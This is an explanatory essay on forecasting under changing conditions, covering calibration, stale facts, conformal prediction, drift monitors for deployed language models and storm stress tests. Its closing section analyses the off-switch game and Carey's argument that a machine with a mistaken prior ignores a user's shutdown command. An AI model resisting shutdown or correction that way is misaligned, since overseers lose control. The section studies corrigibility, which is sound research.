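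Small reserves also add up. Suppose a plan depends on 5,000 facts, and a program gives each one a probability of 99.9%, although the true figure is much closer to 100%. If the program treats the facts as independent, it will calculate less than a 1% chance that the plan works.

A cap can also be too loose. A limit of 99.9% suits a forecaster who is wrong about once in every 1,000 of her most confident claims, which only a record of thousands of such claims could show. Suppose a language model is wrong on 15% of the trivia questions it is nearly certain about. If it gives each of those answers a probability of 99.9%, its average log loss on them is 1.04, compared with 0.42 if it gives 85%. The 99.9% cap prevents an infinite loss but leaves most of the overconfidence in place. A single cap for all questions is therefore hard to defend, and a forecaster should be able to say which record or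 argument she based her cap on.

### Stored facts

A fact that was true when somebody recorded it may have changed since. If a fact changes with a probability of *h* each month, and does not change back, the probability that it is still true after *t* months is at most

(1 − h)ᵗ

If *h* is 1%, this is 0.99¹² after a year, or about 0.89. So someone who was completely sure of the fact when she stored it should be at most about 89% sure of it a year later.

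| Chance of change per month | Highest confidence after 1 year | Highest confidence after 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 89% | 70% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% |

The top row might suit a country's capital city, and the middle row might suit the name of its leader. The count of months starts over when somebody checks the fact again. The limit doesn't apply to a fact that can change back, such as whether a seasonal café is open.

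This rule would have helped the chatbot that denied Nicolás Maduro's capture. Its training data ended about 15 months before the news. If national leaders lose office at a rate of 1% a month, then before the user mentioned Maduro, the chatbot should have given a 14% chance that he was no longer president. At half that rate, the chance would have been 7%. Most of that probability comes from ordinary ways of leaving office, such as resignation or death, so it doesn't make a foreign attack likely, but it is enough to justify a web search.

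The monthly rate usually comes from counting how often similar facts have changed. A constant rate is wrong when a change is scheduled. A president who must leave office on January 20 is less likely than average to be replaced on January 19, but is certain to be replaced the next day unless the law changes. Taleb's turkey had the same problem, because its count of past meals didn't account for Thanksgiving.

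### The fixed-share algorithm

"Model A is better than model B" can also go out of date. A forecaster who follows Bayes' theorem may become so sure of A that she takes a very long time to notice. In *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998), Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed an algorithm, called *fixed share*, that prevents this. In its version for the log loss, the forecaster gives each model a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, she does the following:

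1. She averages the models' forecasts according to their weights.
2. Once she knows the outcome, she multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to it, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' theorem.
3. She takes a fixed share of each model's weight and distributes it among the others.

Suppose models A and B start with equal weights, and the evidence favors A by 2 to 1 in each of 100 rounds. Without the third step, B's odds halve every round, and its weight falls to about 10⁻³⁰. If the evidence then starts to favor B by 2 to 1, the models take another 100 rounds to return to equal weights.

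Now suppose the models exchange 1% of their weights at every step. B's weight stops falling at about 0.02, because the evidence halves it to 0.01 and A's contribution brings it back up to 0.02. It can then recover quickly:

| Steps in favor of B | B's weight without the exchange | B's weight with a 1% exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.02 |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.32 |
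| 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.49 |
| 6 | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

While A is still the better model, the exchange makes the combined forecast only slightly worse than A's alone. B's 2% adds about 0.01 to the log loss per step, or 1 over 100 steps. Over all 200 steps, a forecaster without the exchange has a total log loss 69 higher than that of someone who knew exactly when to switch from A to B. With the exchange, the difference is at most about 7.

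Fixed share follows from Bayes' theorem if the forecaster assumes a 1% chance, at each step, that the other model will become the better one. The exchange therefore applies the rule for stored facts to the claim "A is the better model". As with that rule, the rate is an assumption. A forecaster who sets it too high keeps giving weight to bad models, while setting it too low makes her slow to react when the other model becomes better.

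Herbster and Warmuth's guarantees hold for any sequence of outcomes, but they compare the forecaster only with the best sequence of models on her list. If the world changes in a way that neither model A nor model B can predict, switching quickly between them won't help much. She can add a broad alternative as a third model, which will gain weight when the other two fail.

### Recalibrating AI forecasts

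If an AI system has been overconfident, its developers can correct its forecasts without retraining it. *Temperature scaling*, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularized in 2017, divides all of a network's scores by the same number, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the bird classifier's scores of 5, 2 and 0 become 2.5, 1 and 0, and its probability for "swan" falls from 95% to 77%. The developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on examples the network wasn't trained on.

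*Platt scaling*, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*. Applied to the log odds of a forecast, it is

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

If *b* is 0, a value of *a* below 1 moves forecasts toward 50%, and a value above 1 moves them away from it. As long as *a* is positive, neither method can change which of two forecasts is higher, so neither can help a system tell likely events from unlikely ones.

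In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) built the *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator*, a small language model that reads a question along with another model's forecast and corrects the forecast. It outputs a range of plausible probabilities, described by a combination of Beta distributions. The average is the corrected forecast, and the width of the range is a measure of uncertainty. They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, using both the outcomes and the human forecasts. They also restricted the shape of the distributions to discourage extreme forecasts.

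They tested it on later questions from the same two sites, then on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which it had not seen in training. They compared it with Platt scaling and with *isotonic regression*, which replaces each forecast with a value from a fitted staircase that never goes down. These are the expected calibration errors for forecasts by Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
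| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated forecast, uncorrected | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |

On Kalshi, the two older methods made the forecasts worse than leaving them uncorrected. The same happened with a smaller Qwen model. This was probably because Kalshi's questions were harder for the model, which picked the right side 61% of the time there, compared with 80% on the other sites. A correction fitted to the easier questions couldn't account for that. The new calibrator did much better, perhaps because it reads the question. However, the test involved a change of website within roughly the same period, which is much milder than a change in the world.

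Another approach uses a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used one to more than halve the calibration error of its main forecasting model, which had been right only 70% of the time when its stated confidence was about 93%. Probes also reduced the expected calibration error of two general models, from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

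The probes kept some of their advantage on unfamiliar material. On questions based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, the main probe's error was 0.140, against 0.178 for stated confidence. But the probe's error was about three times what it had been on the original test questions. On mathematics problems, one model's stated confidence, after isotonic regression, was slightly better calibrated than a probe. The researchers work for Goodfire and Eternis, and Eternis developed the main model, so independent tests would be useful.

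### Corrections toward the extremes

A system that is too cautious needs the opposite correction. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in every category of ConfidenceBench, and lowering its confidence further would have made its forecasts worse. The AIA Forecaster, which Rohan Alur and colleagues described in 2025, averages several forecasts by language models. Its developers found that the averages tended to be too close to 50%, and used Platt scaling to move them closer to 0% or 100%.

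Averaging can cause such caution even when each forecast is well calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that favors "yes" by 4 to 1. Both now forecast 80%, so their average is also 80%. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, somebody who had both would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If they had found the *same* evidence, 80% would be right. How far to move an average toward 0% or 100% therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

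This correction changes the odds most when a forecast is already extreme. With *a* at 1.5, 80% becomes 89%, and 99% becomes 99.9%, which reduces the chance of being wrong in the second case by a factor of about ten. Few systems have a long enough record at 99% to justify that. It seems sensible to apply the correction first and then mix in a broad alternative, because the mixing leaves moderate forecasts almost unchanged and limits extreme ones.

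### What past errors can't show

All of these corrections are fitted to forecasts whose outcomes are already known. If nothing unusual happened in the period those forecasts cover, the fitted temperature or probe makes no allowance for unusual events, just as banks' models fitted to the calm decade before 2007 made little allowance for a crisis. To decide how much probability to reserve for such events, a developer has to look at a longer history or at other fields and judge how similar they are to her own situation.

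Probabilities that are right over the long run can still be far too high during a crisis. Suppose that 95% of the forecasts a system makes at 95% come true in ordinary months, but only 60% do in the one month in 50 that brings a crisis. Over the long run, 94.3% come true, so a calibrator fitted to data from many crises but unable to detect when one is under way would lower 95% only to about 94%. In a crisis month, 40 out of every 100 such forecasts fail, when users expect about six to.

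## Detecting change and acting on it

If a forecaster's calibrator can't detect when a crisis has begun, she may still notice the change by comparing each new error with her past errors. *Conformal prediction* uses the same comparison to produce a set of answers with a guaranteed hit rate, if past and future cases are exchangeable.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Suppose a forecaster predicts the height of a river every day and has kept 99 forecasts along with the heights that followed.

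1. She works out the size of each of the 99 errors and sorts them from smallest to largest.
2. She looks up the 90th error on the list, which is 30 cm.
3. She forecasts tomorrow's height as usual, and states a range from 30 cm below her figure to 30 cm above it.

If the 99 errors and tomorrow's are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the range has a 90% chance of containing the true height. She doesn't need to assume that the errors follow a bell curve or even that the forecasting model is good, since a bad model only makes the range wider.

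For a multiple-choice question, the set contains every option that a language model gives a probability above some cutoff. The developer chooses the cutoff using questions with known answers. The set might contain one option for an easy question and three for a hard one.

If the forecaster uses the largest of her 99 errors, the method's guarantee rises to 99%. For a higher guarantee, her range would have to include every possible height. A longer record raises this limit, but never to 100%.

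The guarantee is also an average over all days. Her range could contain the true height on 93% of ordinary days and on only 33% of stormy ones. If one day in 20 is stormy, this still averages 90%.

### Changed questions and changed settings

The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases differ from the old ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sets are often too small when a language model is given questions from an unfamiliar subject. The paper's remedy gives more weight to the old questions that most resemble the new ones. It needs a sample of the new questions but not their answers, so it cannot detect that the right answer to a familiar question has changed. For example, "Who is the president of Venezuela?" looks the same before and after a change of president.

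Changing a technical setting can break the guarantee even when the questions and the model stay the same. Operators often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, or change its temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions with a target of 90%. When developers' and users' settings matched, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the worst combination. These figures are for one choice of users' settings. In other tests the loss was mild, or the sets were larger than necessary, so a fixed allowance cannot correct the problem.

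### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the range after every outcome. Let α be the target rate of misses, such as 0.1, and let αₜ be the rate the forecaster aims for on day t. Her range that day is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. Once she knows the outcome, she sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

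where missₜ is 1 if the true height fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range, and a hit narrows it slightly. With a target of 0.1, nine hits cancel one miss.

Suppose a new dam upstream makes the river harder to predict. The forecaster uses a step size of 0.05 and keeps her old list of errors, the largest of which is 60 cm.

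| Day after the change | αₜ | Range | Error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | ±30 cm | 45 cm | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±36 cm | 55 cm | miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | ±50 cm | 40 cm | hit |
| 4 | 0.015 | ±48 cm | 70 cm | miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | unlimited | any | hit |

On day 5, αₜ is below 0, so the range would have to cover more than 100% of past errors and therefore includes every possible height. It stays unlimited for six days, until the hits have brought αₜ back to 0. A forecaster would do better to add the new errors to her list, and Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the forecasting model on recent data too. They used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the ranges steadier but slower to react.

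They proved that, whatever the data do, the share of misses over T days differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, this bound is about 181/T. After 1,000 days, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%, while after 10,000 it must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. A step size of 0.05 would bring the miss rate to within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 days, but the ranges would swing more.

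This bound does not require exchangeability, but it guarantees nothing about any particular day. A forecaster who gave an unlimited range on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would achieve exactly 90% coverage without knowing anything about rivers. If floods come on 1% of days, she could miss every flood and still meet her target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the bound a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the whole stream.

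Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. With a fixed setting, the ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges contained the actual value close to 90% of the time over two-year windows. They also replayed the county results of the 2020 American presidential election in order of time zone. The fixed method did badly whenever a new time zone began to report, but the adaptive one recovered. In both tests, the forecaster learned each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas someone forecasting an election two years away has to wait two years for the first correction.

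The adjustment can also remove excess caution. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a system for controlling the cost of AI agents' work. It reports that when the developers calibrated the system on short conversations and then used it on long ones, the fixed limit covered 98.8% of cases instead of 90%, so the system rejected work it could have accepted. Adaptive conformal inference brought coverage back to 90.0%.

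### Betting against exchangeability

Adaptive conformal inference widens the ranges without raising an alarm that the world may have changed. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that does raise one. After each new case, the tester calculates p, the share of all errors so far that are at least as large as the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random).

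The tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets on p before seeing each case. If she bets that p will be low, her capital is multiplied by 1.5 − p. As long as nothing changes, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this factor averages 1 and she can't expect to profit. If the errors grow and p is 0.05 each time, every case multiplies her capital by 1.45, and after 13 cases she has about 125.

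The tester's capital measures the evidence against exchangeability. If she starts a fair game with 1, her chance of *ever* reaching 100 is at most 1%. If it were higher, a player who stopped on reaching 100 would end with more than 1 on average, and the game would not be fair. The tester can therefore check her capital after every case and raise an alarm at 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

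She doesn't need to know in advance which way the errors will change. Vovk and colleagues split the capital among betting on low values, betting on high values and not betting, and redistribute 1% of it at every step, much as the fixed-share algorithm redistributes the weights of its models. Vovk (2019) reports in *Testing randomness* that all the methods then known for testing exchangeability as cases arrive one at a time relied on this kind of betting.

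Repeating an ordinary significance test after every case does not limit the overall risk of a false alarm, because each test adds another chance of one. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, repeated testing at the usual 5% level raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing ever changed.

Vovk and colleagues trained programs to predict quality ratings of white wines, then gave them red wines. With a neural network, the capital typically passed 100 after 55 red wines. This delay depended heavily on how they measured strangeness. A test based on each wine's distance from those in the training data took 29 red wines, while one based on the size of another program's errors took 720.

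The betting test takes longer to detect a change if nothing has changed for a long time, because the tester gradually loses her capital and has to win it back. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use versions that in effect start a new tester at every step. With a threshold of 10,000, these versions will eventually raise a false alarm, but on average only after at least 10,000 cases.

None of this would have saved Taleb's turkey. Its thousand meals were all alike, so a tester would have won nothing from them, and the turkey was killed on the first unusual day. A betting test detects changes that affect a run of later cases, such as the new dam or the switch to red wine. It does not protect against a single event that ruins the forecaster before the next observation.

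### Alarms in deployed language models

A language model's errors may be hard to measure, and many things can change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions users' prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, feedback from users and the rules about what it refuses. A monitor that checks only whether answers are getting longer will probably miss a change in the quality of the advice.

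In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor choose what to bet on as the data arrive. One version uses a language model to generate yes-or-no questions that might separate recent texts from earlier ones. In a test with restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language model generated a question about ambiance, and the monitor detected the change almost as fast as one given that question from the start.

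They also tried the method on a hospital's AI scribe, a program that drafts notes of doctors' appointments, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known update. The monitors that learned what to look for raised the alarm much sooner than those with a fixed measure. The update turned out to be an improvement, because doctors made fewer edits to restructure the notes or remove irrelevant material. Such an alarm shows that something has changed, and a person then has to find out whether the change matters.

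*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to avoid alarms about harmless changes. In a simulated example, it monitors a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital starts treating more young adults, whom the program already predicts well, the monitor adjusts without raising an alarm. It raises an alarm if patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill. In the second case the mix of ages has not changed, so the monitor can attribute the alarm to a changed relation between age and illness.

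The measuring instrument may also have changed. Many companies have one language model grade another's answers, so a falling grade can mean that the answers got worse or that the grader became stricter. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of human-graded answers and have the current grader mark them again from time to time. A change in the product can't affect these old answers, so if their grades move, the grader has changed. When Li replaced the grader with a different version, the method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. When he gave the grader stricter instructions, which also disturbed the main monitor, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs.

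### Searching, declining and handing over

After an alarm, the old data is no longer a good guide, so a person can take over the decisions until there is enough new data to retrain the system. Suppose a wrong forecast costs £100 and having an expert check one costs £5. If 95% of forecasts are right, the errors in 100 forecasts cost £500, the same as checking them all. If only 60% are right in a crisis, the errors cost £4,000 and checking still costs £500, so checking saves money, provided the expert understands the crisis better than the system does.

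A chatbot usually has to detect change from a user's single surprising claim, such as a report of Nicolás Maduro's capture, rather than from a stream of errors. The simplest response is to state the date its information ends, so that the user knows a denial may be out of date. A search can settle the matter, but it exposes the chatbot to false reports.

Suppose 1,000 users each make a claim that contradicts the chatbot's stored facts, and 100 of them are right. A search finds apparent confirmation for 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. If the chatbot accepts every confirmed claim, it accepts 95 true ones and 45 false ones, so about a third of what it accepts is false. If it also requires confirmation from a second, independent source with the same error rates, it accepts about 90 true claims and two false ones. Two websites that copied the same hoax count as one source.

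Language models have accepted false information too readily in tests of this kind. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models passages with deliberately altered facts. The models replaced their own correct answers with the false ones more than 60% of the time, though less often when the altered fact was further from the truth. That tendency helps a model reject crude hoaxes, but it also makes the model less likely to accept a true report of something extreme. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 60% figure may not hold for current ones.

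If a search is impossible or the results conflict, the chatbot can decline to answer. When OpenAI publicized the study of hallucination by Kalai and colleagues in 2025, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. If both models could answer the same questions correctly, declining more often prevented 49 errors per 100 questions and lost two right answers.

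Refusing to answer loses unusually few right answers on this test because its makers chose questions that an earlier model got wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, declining half the questions at random would avoid five errors per 100 questions but lose 45 right answers. To do better than this, a model has to decline mostly the questions it would get wrong, and whether it can depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

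Updates can also change how often a system declines requests or passes them to a person. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on the same requests and counting how often they differ in whether they answer, decline or pass the request on. This comparison shows which requests somebody should inspect, but it misses cases where both versions answer and only one is right.

### Stress tests with invented storms

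Developers can find out how a system copes with a change before one happens by testing it on invented extreme cases. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of a real storm in southeast Texas and generates many ways it could continue.

To test whether StormGen could go beyond its training data, researchers withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. They gave the model the opening hours of each one, asked for an extreme storm, and generated 32 continuations. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak rainfall. This result is more encouraging than the failure of the weather model FourCastNet after training without strong cyclones,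 but the tasks differ, because FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme, while StormGen was asked for an extreme one.

Tsao and colleagues also looked for a close match to each of the most severe 2% of storms in the record. StormGen's catalog of generated storms contained one for 45% of them, compared with 33% for an equally large catalog of observed storms, a difference within the margin of error. The usual method, relocating past storms, produced a match for only 3%.

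Such storms are useful because the same rainfall total can produce very different floods. When the researchers scaled 39 recorded rainfall patterns to the same 24-hour total, the middle 80% produced peak flows from about 4,100 to 10,100 cubic metres per second in a model of two Houston watersheds. An engineer who tested a drainage plan against one standard storm would not see this variation.

The engineer can't use StormGen to estimate how often to expect each storm. It tends to make storms too long and too wet. For Harvey, its median estimate of 24-hour rainfall over the two watersheds was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues therefore say that users should treat the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

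In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) chose a target roughly like Hurricane Sandy of 2012, with very low air pressure at a place on the American East Coast. A program then made many small adjustments to the starting weather, taken from two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022, until the simulated storm turned west and hit that place. Its pressure was 919 hectopascals, lower than Sandy's 940. None of 1,000 simulations with random changes to the starting weather produced anything similar. The search found a storm that random sampling would almost certainly have missed, but it does not estimate its probability, and the model was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

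Both methods cover only surprises that somebody can specify. Hakim and Agrawal needed a location and a pressure before they could start, and StormGen produces only hourly rainfall maps. Neither would generate a storm that coincides with a strike by the pump operators unless someone thought of the strike and added it to the exercise. Stress tests can lead a model's developers to plan for an event that the model underrates. They help with events nobody has thought of only by accident, when a defence built against one disaster also works against another.

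### The off-switch game

If nobody can list the surprises beforehand, people will want to be able to stop a machine when they see something going wrong. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a machine would let them. In their *off-switch game*, the machine's only goal is to give its user what she wants, but it may be unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to stop it.

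Suppose the machine is about to delete some old files. The deletion is worth 10 points to the user if she doesn't need the files and -40 if she does. She knows which is true and never makes a mistake. If she stops the machine, the value is 0 points.

| Machine's credence that she wants the deletion | Delete at once | Switch off | Let her decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −15 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
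| 0.999 | 9.95 | 0 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The figures are the points the machine expects in each case. At a credence of 0.9, letting her decide is worth 4 points more than deleting at once, because it keeps the benefit and removes the risk. At a credence of 1, the machine gains nothing by letting her stop it, because it expects her to approve.

A machine that is certain is then indifferent between asking and acting, and any small penalty for asking makes it act alone. If the user sometimes presses the switch by mistake and stops 5% of the deletions she actually wants, letting her decide is worth 9.5 points to this machine, compared with 10 for deleting at once, so it does better by ignoring her. A machine with a credence of 0.999 also prefers to delete the files at once, and only a credence below about 0.988 makes it prefer to ask. So Cromwell's rule isn't enough to make a machine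 accept correction, because the machine's doubt also has to be large enough to outweigh the user's mistakes.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine learns a person's goals from her behavior. It obeys her command to stop only because it treats the command as information about what she values. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that this incentive to obey disappears if the designers have made a mistake in the machine's prior or in its description of what people may want. If the prior gives her real reason for the command a probability of zero, the machine learns nothing useful from the command.

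Suppose the designers forgot that old files can be evidence in a lawsuit. The machine is unsure whether the user's goal is to make space for photos or for videos, but deleting the files is worth 10 points either way, so it is sure that she wants them deleted. When she presses the switch, it concludes that her hand slipped, just as the naturalist concluded that somebody had dyed the black specimen.

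The designers could reserve some probability for reasons they haven't thought of. That helps only if they reserve enough and the machine treats someone pressing the switch as evidence for those reasons. Mistakes in the same prior could undermine both conditions. Carey argues that a machine should obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance as long as one small, verified module works correctly. Engineers can check a small module far more thoroughly than everything a machine believes about human wishes, though Carey acknowledges that simple ways of building in such a guarantee have their own difficulties. Limiting which files the machine can delete would also cap the loss, whatever the machine's credence.
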